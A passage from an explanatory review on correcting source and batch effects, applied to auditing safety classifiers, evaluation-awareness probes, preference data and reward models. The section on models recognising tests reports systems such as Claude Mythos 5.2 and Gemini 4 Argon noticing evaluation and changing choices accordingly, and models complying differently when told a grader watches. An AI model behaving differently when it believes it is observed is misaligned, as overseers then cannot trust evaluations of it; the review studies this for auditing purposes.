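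The design also showed that the site feature that mattered most was the direction in which the scanner encoded the image, followed by the manufacturer, the receiving coil and the scanner model. This is more useful than a list of hospitals, because someone can change a scanner setting.

When Yamashita and colleagues subtracted only the measurement bias, it fell by 29%, which left most of it in place, compared with a 3% reduction for ComBat. This comparison gives their method an advantage because they trained it on half of the travellers' sessions and tested it on the other half, with the same nine people in both, while ComBat received none of those sessions. In a test on outside data, the travelling-subject method improved predictions of depression, age and schizophrenia. ComBat did best on depression and age, but made predictions of schizophrenia worse than no correction did.

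The model also assumes that a scanner shifts everyone's readings by the same amount. The review *Image harmonization* notes that travelling-subject models of this kind adjust averages but not spread, and data from nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 can't show whether the shift is the same for older patients. Similarly, one annotator pool may use all of a ten-point scale while another rarely leaves the middle, or one pool may be stricter than another only about medical advice. An auditor should therefore have every pool rate the same responses, chosen to cover the full range of quality and topic, and check whether the pools differ by the same amount throughout.

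The order of measurements also matters when the thing being measured can change. In *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes*, eight people visited four British sites during the pandemic, in an order determined by travel restrictions. Annotators change too, as they tire or learn, so each pool should see the shared responses in random order, mixed in with its normal work.

### Reference samples and the ratio method

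Sending people round the country is expensive. A laboratory can instead include a little of the same reference material in every batch and express its other readings relative to the reference material's reading. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, tested this on measurements of gene activity, proteins and metabolites (the small molecules that cells process).

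The argument for it takes one line. Suppose a laboratory's reading of a substance is proportional to its concentration, $I = kC$, and $k$ changes from batch to batch. For a study sample and a reference sample in the same batch,

$$\frac{I_{\text{study}}}{I_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{kC_{\text{study}}}{kC_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{C_{\text{study}}}{C_{\text{ref}}},$$

so $k$ cancels. If the concentrations are 20 and 10, a batch that doubles everything gives 40/20 and one that halves everything gives 10/5. Both ratios are 2.

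The researchers used cells from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. One twin's cells served as the reference, and the task was to tell the other three people apart across 15 batches. In the balanced arrangement, every batch contained one sample from each of the three. In the confounded arrangement, each batch contained samples from only one person, with five batches per person. Both arrangements had 45 study samples, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance because they knew whose cells were in each sample.

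In the balanced arrangement, ComBat and mean-centring, which subtracts each batch's average, grouped the samples by person perfectly when the analysis combined all three kinds of measurement. In the confounded arrangement, their groupings matched the true ones about as well as chance would. Each batch's average then included the biology of the person in that batch, so subtracting it removed the differences between people. The ratio method worked well in both arrangements.

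Surrogate variable analysis also did well in the confounded arrangement, which is surprising because it can't separate a source from a property when the two coincide. It probably did well because each person still had five batches, and the method could learn from differences among those batches, which can't come from the person. An auditor with several harmful and several harmless datasets is in a similar position, but the result doesn't apply to an auditor with only one of each.

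The ratio method also tolerated poor reference samples fairly well. Yu and colleagues measured how clearly the three people could be distinguished from technical noise, on a scale where uncorrected gene-activity data scored below zero. After they reduced the readings for 10% of the reference's genes to an eighth of their true values, the corrected data still scored 17.1 in the balanced arrangement and 14.8 in the confounded one. Three reference samples on a plate of 96 add about 3% to the cost. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* repeated the method on four other reference samples and several measuring platforms, and the batch effects largely disappeared.

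The ratio method can't correct a gene that only men have if the reference is female. It needs the same reference in every batch, and nobody can add one to existing data. The test was also easy, because the reference and study samples were the same type of cell from one family. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier simulation study in which every method, including the ratio method, got worse under strong confounding.

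The equivalent for annotation is to include the same few dozen responses in every batch and score the other responses relative to them. If one pool simply rates everything higher, a developer can subtract the difference measured on the shared responses. A shared set with no medical answers can't correct for a pool's strictness about medicine. For prompts, a developer could give two vendors the same 50 briefs and compare what they write, though nobody can do this retroactively for AdvBench.

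### Rewriting prompts across formats

In a crossed design, source and property vary independently. Auditors who can't collect such data can try to write the missing combinations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) did this for probes meant to detect evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real users' messages. Only the benchmark questions have a rigid layout, so a probe can succeed by recognising it.

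Devbunova built four sets of prompts. The benchmark-style evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of the dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. There was no existing set of deployment prompts in benchmark format, so Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

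The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the questions' lengths, leaving 1,076 of each. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual messages, to tell them apart. The paired probe was trained on all four sets, with a fifth of the examples held out for testing. The table shows the share of each set that each probe labelled "evaluation" at one of the later layers.

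| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their layout. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages "evaluation" and missed every evaluation prompt that looked casual. Results at other layers were almost the same. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, and the standard probe labelled about 0% of those "evaluation", so neither formality nor DeepSeek's style explains the 94.5%. Together, these results are strong evidence against the standard probe for this model.

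The first version of the experiment nearly hid the effect. DeepSeek had sometimes filled in the answer when it rewrote a message, and the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of those rewrites "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94% to 95%. Reading a sample of the rewrites before using them can catch this kind of problem.

### Whether the repaired probe still reads the source

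Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to recognise context, but it may have learned to recognise source instead. (This is an inference from how the data were built, not an argument Devbunova makes.) In the paired training data, each context appeared in each format, but each source appeared in only one context. Every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only deployment prompts. A probe could therefore get the same scores by learning that lines from MuTual are "evaluation" and text by DeepSeek is "deployment". The test examples were a random fifth of the same sets, so they can't rule this out.

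Length may also have helped. Devbunova matched lengths only for the two sets in standard training. The MuTual lines were shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, so deployment prompts tended to be longer in both formats.

The MuTual result looks the most suspicious. The paired probe labelled 100% of the conversations' opening lines "evaluation", although an opening line on its own has little to mark it as part of a test. The probe also labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench "deployment", even though those prompts exist only for testing. A probe that detected particular datasets would produce this pattern. However, most harmful requests in those benchmarks look like something a user might type, so a probe that did detect context could mislabel them too.

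DeepSeek's formal rewrites are some counterevidence, since the standard probe did not misclassify them as tests. But that probe's training data included none of DeepSeek's writing. The paired probe was trained on DeepSeek's writing, always labeled "deployment", so it could classify the rewrites quite differently.

Two checks could show whether the paired probe is detecting the source of its data. DeepSeek-V3 could rewrite MMLU questions using the same instructions, and a probe that recognises DeepSeek's style should label many of them "deployment". Somebody could also collect opening lines from ordinary conversations that no benchmark uses. If the probe labels those "evaluation", it has learned to recognise lines of dialogue. Devbunova has released the code and data, so neither check would take long.

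Passing both would not prove that the probe detects context, because in this dataset "context" mostly means where a prompt came from. To settle the question, the auditor can take requests from many origins and make four versions of each, one for every combination of context (test or real use) and format (casual or benchmark). The surrounding text has to state the context, in many different wordings. The same models should rewrite every version, including those that need no change of format, and lengths should match. The auditor then trains the probe on some origins, rewriters and wordings and tests it on the others. Accuracy should fall to about 50% if the probe detects source, since each request appears equally often under both labels, and stay well above that if it detects context.

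### Rewrites that leave the original text in place

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, using Devbunova's prompts for part of the study. They first asked the models directly whether chat transcripts came from an evaluation. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four sets, the best of 32 models reached 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both no better than guessing. Both models were over 90% accurate on evaluation prompts in benchmark format but close to 0% on deployment prompts in the same format, so their direct answers also depended on format.

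Probes trained on other evaluation data did somewhat better on the four sets, with AUCs at the best layer between 0.63 and 0.75 across ten Gemma models. Devbunova's paired probe separated the sets almost perfectly. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but one would expect a gap this large if most of the paired probe's success came from features of these particular datasets.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models represent evaluation context even when their answers don't show it. They tested this by asking a model whether its developer was overseeing it. Changing the prompt reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the changes damaged the model's answer but left its internal representation intact.

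The changes they list for this test are much milder than Devbunova's. One adds instructions about answer format at the end, and the other two add text at the beginning saying that the assistant is being tested. All three keep the original question word for word, along with any cue to its origin. The probe's success therefore shows that the signal is still detectable when text is added, but not that it is independent of wording. They also tried neutral paraphrases, which lowered accuracy significantly in 13 of 36 models. Testing the probe on those paraphrases would have mattered most, but they report no score for it.

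### Negative controls

A negative control is data in which the property is known to be absent or constant, so any signal in it must come from something else. A well-developed example from genomics is the RUV ("removal of unwanted variation") methods of the statisticians Johann Gagnon-Bartsch and Terry Speed, which rely on genes that the property under study does not affect. *Systematic noise degrades gene co-expression signals but can be corrected* recommends using housekeeping genes. Every cell needs these genes for basic upkeep, so their activity should be fairly constant.

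The model, as *Correcting gene expression data* writes it, is

$$Y = X\beta + W\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

In this equation only, $Y$ is the table of measurements, with a row for each sample and a column for each gene, and $X$ is the property of interest. $W$ contains the unobserved, unwanted factors. For the control genes, $\beta$ is zero, so their readings are just $W\alpha$ plus noise. The analyst estimates $W$ from patterns shared among those genes alone, then includes that estimate when measuring the property's effect on the other genes. Unlike surrogate variable analysis, RUV doesn't have to subtract the property's apparent effect first, because the property doesn't affect the control genes.

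This still doesn't work for a fully separated design, because $W$ and $X$ are then the same column and the data determine only $\beta+\alpha$. The control genes would show that the batches differ, but not how much of the difference in any other gene is due to the batch. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* similarly warns about a variant that compares replicate samples. When analysts have no known controls and treat every gene as a control, the variant needs proper randomisation and fails under perfect confounding.

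Choosing controls takes judgement. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts a set of genes as controls if several measures show that it helps to remove unwanted variation, whether or not the genes are ideal controls. This is reasonable where researchers can check the result against known biology. An auditor of a safety classifier usually has no such check, and could end up choosing whichever controls make the classifier look good.

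For language models, control examples are easier to find than control features. The auditor can collect harmless prompts from every source and compare the classifier's average scores. All the prompts are harmless, so any differences must come from topic, style or something else about the source. The control has to contain the suspected cue. Nayan and colleagues ran the same 120 harmless prompts twice and found that the measured rate of compliance changed by at most 0.0083, or one prompt in 120. This is good evidence that their software was stable, but it can't show how a change of framing affects a harmless prompt, because the framing didn't change.

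In another control, they pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a random direction, for comparison with a direction associated with evaluation. The paper says that random directions reproduced none of the effects, but its figures support that for only one of the two ways they pushed. Without any push, the model's AUC for recognising evaluations was 0.676. Pushing one way along the learned direction lowered it to 0.552, while with the random direction it was 0.685. Pushing the opposite way lowered it to 0.601 with the learned direction and 0.608 with the random one.

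### Hiding the part that carries the property

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that isn't given the part of the input on which the answer should depend. For example, an auditor could check an honesty evaluation by training a classifier on the questions alone. If it predicts which answers are honest with an AUC of 0.9, most of the labels can be predicted from the questions. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues of how language models answer multiple-choice questions without being shown the question. Verma's classifier, which classified news articles by subject tag alone, was also a partial-input baseline.

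This is the only one of the five designs that works on existing data with complete separation, and it takes almost no effort. But like a source classifier, it can't show that the audited model uses the shortcut. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since some cues appear only when the parts are combined, such as an answer that repeats the question's wording.

The method works best when the input has separate fields, because an auditor can simply hide one, such as the response. Harm is harder to hide because the evidence for it can be spread throughout a prompt. An auditor who masks every noun in a request for malware may leave the phrase "without getting caught", which is still good evidence of harm. Sometimes the visible part also predicts the property for legitimate reasons. Models lie more often in response to some questions than others, and a classifier that sees only the questions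 can learn which ones.

### When the model recognises the test

In a behavioural evaluation, the model under test can look for these cues itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests of new models. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

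The 96% counts episodes in which the model raised the question of whether it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model decided that it was, or whether it then acted differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the models' choices changed, or whether the changes made the models look safer.

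Random assignment could show whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour. The evaluator would run each task in two versions, one with those signs and one without, and compare what the model does. Nayan and colleagues tried something close to this with 200 harmful requests and 35 open models, most of them small. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. An academic framing made no difference, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drops. Perhaps both statements suggested that the answer would have consequences. Without the statement that the situation was real, the study would have seemed to show that these models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

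## Preference data, annotator pools and reward models

Preference data usually consist of choices between two responses to the same prompt. This format removes some source effects without any extra experiment, because anything that makes both responses more appealing by the same amount can't change which one the annotator chooses. Other sources still affect the choice, including the style of the model that wrote each response and the annotator's priorities.

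### Which source effects cancel

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer either one. If one response's reward is a point higher, the predicted chance that the annotator will prefer it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probabilities to the choices annotators made.

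Now suppose that annotator $a$ privately scores each response as

$$u_a(x,y) = t_x + \ell_a + \mathbf{w}_a\cdot\mathbf{f}(y) + s_{g(y)}.$$

Here $t_x$ is an offset for the prompt or its template, $\ell_a$ is the annotator's general leniency, $\mathbf{f}(y)$ lists the response's qualities, $\mathbf{w}_a$ is the weight this annotator gives to each, and $s_{g(y)}$ is the appeal of the style of the model $g$ that wrote the response. Subtracting the scores of two responses to one prompt gives

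$$u_a(x,y)-u_a(x,y') = \mathbf{w}_a\cdot\big(\mathbf{f}(y)-\mathbf{f}(y')\big) + s_{g(y)}-s_{g(y')}.$$

The prompt offset and the leniency are gone, but the annotator's weights remain. The difference in style also remains unless the same model wrote both responses.

For example, suppose response 1 scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and response 2 scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for warmth. Annotator A gives accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, while annotator B gives accuracy 0.5 and warmth 1. A's leniency is 1 and B's is −1, the template adds 3, and the style of the model behind response 1 is worth 0.5.

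| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | Chance that response 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Annotator B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 50% |

A different template would change all four scores but none of the differences. Without the style effect, annotator A would choose response 1 62% of the time and the other annotator would choose it 38% of the time, so an equal mix of the two would choose each response half the time. With the style effect, the same mix chooses response 1 62% of the time. The mix also matters, because if nine in ten annotators were like A, response 1 would win 60% of the time even without the style effect.

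Leniency cancels only if the same annotator judges both responses. Suppose annotator A had rated only response 2 and annotator B only response 1, and the developer had paired the two ratings. Response 2 would win by 6.0 to 4.5, although neither annotator prefers it. Any tendency to favour one side of the screen doesn't cancel even when the same annotator judges both responses, so developers should randomise the order.

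The prompt offset cancels only if it adds the same amount to both responses' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the kind of prompt rarely has such a simple effect. For instance, people want a summary to be more concise than a story, so the task changes which of two responses they prefer.

Adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of preferring one response to another unchanged. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine how high the reward should be for one prompt relative to another. If an auditor finds that prompts from one dataset get higher average rewards, the difference isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one if the developer compares rewards across prompts, for example by discarding every response below a fixed score.

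### What reward models memorise

The best evidence on which sources matter in practice comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much better a reward model predicts a particular choice when that choice was in its training data. For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$,

$$\text{CM} = E\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - E\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

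If reward models give the right answer a probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.40 otherwise, the pair's memorization is the difference, 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, memorization is 0.05, because the models could mostly work out the answer from other examples. Memorization is also near zero when both probabilities are very low, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

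To estimate the two averages, they trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They held out whole users, so no model was tested on a person whose other choices it had trained on.

The two preference datasets have very different sources. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 58,000 response pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, the user scores up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. The winning model then writes both responses in each later turn. The subset of Community Alignment used here has about 770 English-speaking users and 137,000 pairs, and a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote every response.

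Verhoeven and colleagues then described each pair by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusals, plus what the datasets recorded about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict memorization from this description and used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, to see which mattered. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

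In PRISM, the identity of the generating models had the largest average effect on predicted memorization, at 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the user preferred one response and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models never received the names of the generating models, so they must have picked up their styles. They consistently gave higher rewards to responses from some models, and they memorised the pairs in which a user had rejected one of those responses. The reward models did much worse on such pairs when they were held out than when they were in the training data.

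The ranking of features depends somewhat on the measure, though. When Verhoeven and colleagues tested how well each group of features predicted memorization on its own, model identity explained 2% of the variation and strength of preference explained 21%. Model identity explained more of the variation in the two separate terms, at 27% for pairs in training and 12% for held-out pairs.

Community Alignment used only one model to generate responses, and strength of preference ranked first. User information ranked second, mostly because the reward models did badly on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people wrote English as well as the others and asked about similar topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to find less educated participants.

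The researchers treat this as memorization of how the dataset was made, which is plausible, but education and recruitment wave are almost the same variable in this dataset. About 13% of the users came from the second wave, and almost all of them had at most a secondary education. Only about 2% of the users, about 15 people, had that level of education and came from the first wave. The reward models may have performed poorly because of the wave, because of real differences in what less educated people prefer, or because of both.

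The reward models were also small, based on Llama 3.2 1B, and training changed only added parameters amounting to 2% of the total. A reduced version of the study with the 3B model gave strongly correlated results, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10B. They also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one (65% in PRISM, falling to 63%). Developers who stop earlier will probably see less memorization.

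The paper describes its results as associations, not causal effects. Its estimates are also noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. It suggests that a causal test would have to edit the reward model's internal representations. Changing the data can also provide causal evidence, for example by rewriting a response in another model's style and checking whether its reward changes.

### How strongly rewards follow a model's style

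Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for style effects in five finished reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. They took 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts, written by 24 language models. For each response, they calculated how typical it was of a language model $m$ compared with nine others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x),$$

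where $s_m$ is the log-probability that model $m$ assigns to the response, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median matters because some text is easy for every model to predict. They then correlated this score with the reward.

The average absolute correlation was about 0.1 for each reward model, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks. The highest correlation was 0.37, or about 14% of the variance. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

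These correlations could just mean that Qwen2.5 7B writes well. The results for Llama 2 7B, a much older model, are harder to explain that way. Text typical of Llama 2 got lower rewards from the three Skywork reward models (correlations of −0.12 to −0.21) but higher rewards from an older reward model built on DeBERTa (0.16). All four scored the same responses, and text typical of Llama 2 can't be both better and worse than the rest, so at least one of them was rewarding something other than quality. It was most likely the DeBERTa model, which is barely more accurate than guessing on the benchmark.

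However, Fein and colleagues calculated these correlations across prompts, and the comparisons used in training don't determine the offset a reward model adds to every response to a given prompt. Some of the correlation may come from these offsets, which cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In their results for length on one set of prompts, the average absolute correlation with reward was 0.32 across prompts but 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. For style, they report only the correlation across prompts. An auditor should instead correlate the difference in reward within each pair with the difference in $\Delta s_m$.

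### When the prompt reveals the annotator's objective

Preference data can also reveal its source through the link between prompts and annotators. In HH-RLHF, annotators always judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on provocative ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which prompt and objective matched from 50% (no link) to 100% (the original HH-RLHF design). They tested the models separately on matching and mismatched pairs.

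| Matching pairs in training | Simple model, matching | Simple model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matching | Adversarial model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective and was penalised for encoding the kind of prompt. The simple model had neither feature. For both models, a stronger link raised accuracy on matching pairs and lowered it on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data collected in the same way as the training data would have seen the score improve as the problem got worse, as in the pneumonia study that varied disease rates between hospitals.

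The kind of prompt doesn't cancel out here because it affects which response wins. If cautious responses usually win in the harmless part, the rules "reward caution when the objective is harmlessness" and "reward caution when the prompt is provocative" fit the original data equally well.

Some of the apparent errors on mismatched pairs may be errors in the synthetic labels. Real preference data also rarely record the annotator's objective, which these models received as an input.

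### Evidence about annotators

Researchers have long known that labels depend on who assigns them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study by Sap and colleagues which found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic. Researchers have recently looked for similar patterns in the models themselves.

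*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys and had them score every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with how each demographic group had answered. The ranking of groups from best to worst match was similar across the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

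This doesn't show that annotator pools were responsible, because Elle didn't trace the opinions back to the preference data. Three of the seven reward models came from OpenAssistant, so those three may share training data. There may also be a statistical explanation. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its probabilities will be nearly equal, and it will match whichever group is most evenly divided.

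*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studies safety labels by treating a language model as another annotator in a content-moderation dataset and measuring which people it most resembles. With profiles built from three of the datasets, the models consistently least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most resembled women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern varied by model when the profile was built from a fourth dataset and compared with that dataset's own annotators. If groups differ in this way, an annotator pool's make-up can change how accurate a safety classifier appears to be.

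*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It asked ten people to choose the better action in each of a large set of everyday scenarios, collecting about 23,000 judgements. Every recorded demographic group chose the action showing a given trait about equally often. But groups with equal averages can still disagree. If one group favours assertiveness at work and another favours it at home, both may choose it half the time. The equal rates are therefore reassuring about overall leanings, but are weaker evidence about the weights that remain in paired comparisons. The study recommends larger and more culturally varied samples.

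Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work changes what annotators reward, so that the same person would choose differently after weeks of labelling distressing material. They offer this as a hypothesis, without new data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they note that much less exists for preference ranking.

The formal argument is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Let $p_z$ be the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ when the annotator is in state $z$. The reward model learns from the average, $\bar p = E_z[p_z]$. If states vary randomly around a stable preference, they act like noise, which more data averages out. If many annotators are in the same shifted state for months, the average itself shifts away from the stable preference, and more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average.

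Correlation between annotators also means that the data contain less information than they seem to. By the usual formula, $n$ judgements with an average correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so 1,000 judgements with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 91.

Fatigue distorts paired comparisons if it leads an annotator to start choosing the shorter response, but not if it only makes them score everything lower. Datasets seldom record hours worked or what an annotator saw earlier, though they often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identifiers. With both, an auditor can treat a person's early and late judgements as two sources and check whether the choices change on comparable pairs.

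### Is a model's identity evidence of quality?

Better language models write better answers, so a reward model that recognises their style has learned a real sign of quality. In PRISM, the average rewards ranked the 21 models much as the users' scores did (a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings). Anyone who knew that one model usually beat another would also predict that the first would win.

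This is a fair defence when the reward model compares responses from different models, but it is much weaker for the main uses of reward models. In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt come from the model in training. In best-of-N sampling, one model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Since the responses share an author in both cases, authorship can't help identify the better one, and rewarding another model's style only teaches or selects that style.

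An auditor can measure how well a reward model predicts preferences beyond recognising which model wrote each response. Suppose model G's responses beat model H's 70% of the time. A reward model that recognises only the source will get 70% of these pairs right by always scoring G higher. The auditor can check whether G's lead in reward over H is larger in the pairs G won than in the pairs it lost. The AUC for this comparison is 0.5 if the reward depends only on the source. Repeating the comparison separately for each combination of generating models keeps their average quality from affecting the result.

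Pairs from a single generator remove $s_g$. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models performed worse when both responses came from the same model, especially on pairs in the training data. This would be expected if the reward models had been relying on the generator's identity, but two responses from one model are more alike and so harder to rank. In PRISM, these pairs also come mostly from later turns. The auditor should therefore compare them with mixed pairs from similar conversations in which users expressed equally strong preferences.

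Holding out generators is a form of leave-one-source-out testing. It assumes that what makes an answer good would stay the same with a different labeller or a different model writing the answers, while the correlations between quality and style might change (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*). A reward model that has learned to judge quality should therefore still do well on pairs that include answers from a model not in its training data. The auditor should hold out whole model families, because a model trained on another's output can write much like it.

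The assumption is weaker for annotators, since people can disagree about what makes an answer good. If a reward model trained on the first recruitment wave does badly on the second, it may have learned the first group's habits, or the second group may want something else. About 2% of Community Alignment's conversations start from prompts that several users received, so an auditor could check whether the two waves choose differently between identical responses. If they choose alike on these shared prompts but the reward model still fails on the second wave's other prompts, a difference in preferences is an unlikely explanation. The comparison would be rough, since the second wave has only about 100 people.

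Style-matched pairs test the remaining possibility, that the reward model detects quality but adds a bonus for style. The auditor has one language model rewrite both responses in the same style and checks that the facts haven't changed. The auditor should then run a source classifier on the rewrites, because paraphrasing alone left most authors identifiable in the study of five language models described earlier. Matching on length alone isn't enough, and training on pairs matched only on length can make a reward model rely more on some other cue, a problem called reward bias substitution.

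Srivastava and colleagues train on another kind of pair that would also work as a negative control. They attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model should score them about equally, and consistently higher scores for one author's answers would have to come from style. But if one of the two is a polite refusal or contains something dangerous, a difference in scores may be justified even under the wrong question.

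### What reward-model benchmarks check

A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with one response marked as better, and the score is the share of prompts for which the reward model rates that response higher. The benchmark can overlap with the reward model's training data in the prompts, the models that generated the responses, or the people or programs that marked the better response.

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, took many of its pairs from the chatbot tests MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). RewardBench's creators checked the labels by hand. The 2024 study also found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them for training.

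About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots. Of the eight earlier benchmarks or parts of benchmarks in the paper's comparison, only one used unseen prompts. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. Reward models choose among four responses instead of two, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

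Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, whose scores on the two benchmarks were more closely related than those of other developers' models. They take this as a sign that other developers may have tuned their models to the first version of the benchmark.

RewardBench 2 compared its prompts with 20 common evaluations of language models and made sure that none overlapped. This keeps the benchmark independent of the tests that developers later run on the trained language model, but the check did not cover the preference datasets that reward models learn from. The new benchmark has harder tasks and more responses to choose from, and either could explain lower scores, so Verhoeven and colleagues go too far in citing it as having shown that performance drops without prompts similar to the training data.

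Even when a benchmark uses new prompts, a reward model can still use what it learned about the styles of particular language models if those models wrote responses in both the benchmark and the training data. For the 495 prompts that test focus in RewardBench 2, the way a response was produced coincides with its label. The good response answers the original prompt, and the three bad ones answer slightly altered versions. The best reward models score above 98% on this test, compared with at most 66% on following precise instructions. The high scores may reflect a real ability to detect off-topic answers, which the altered prompts are meant to produce. An auditor could check by obtaining the responses to the altered prompts and scoring them as answers to those prompts, where they should beat the response to the original prompt.

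The source of a reward model also affects how well its benchmark score predicts its usefulness. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found that benchmark scores correlated with results at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B, by reinforcement learning. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than Tulu 3 8B, even if it had one of the highest scores. They were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may partly explain this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model.

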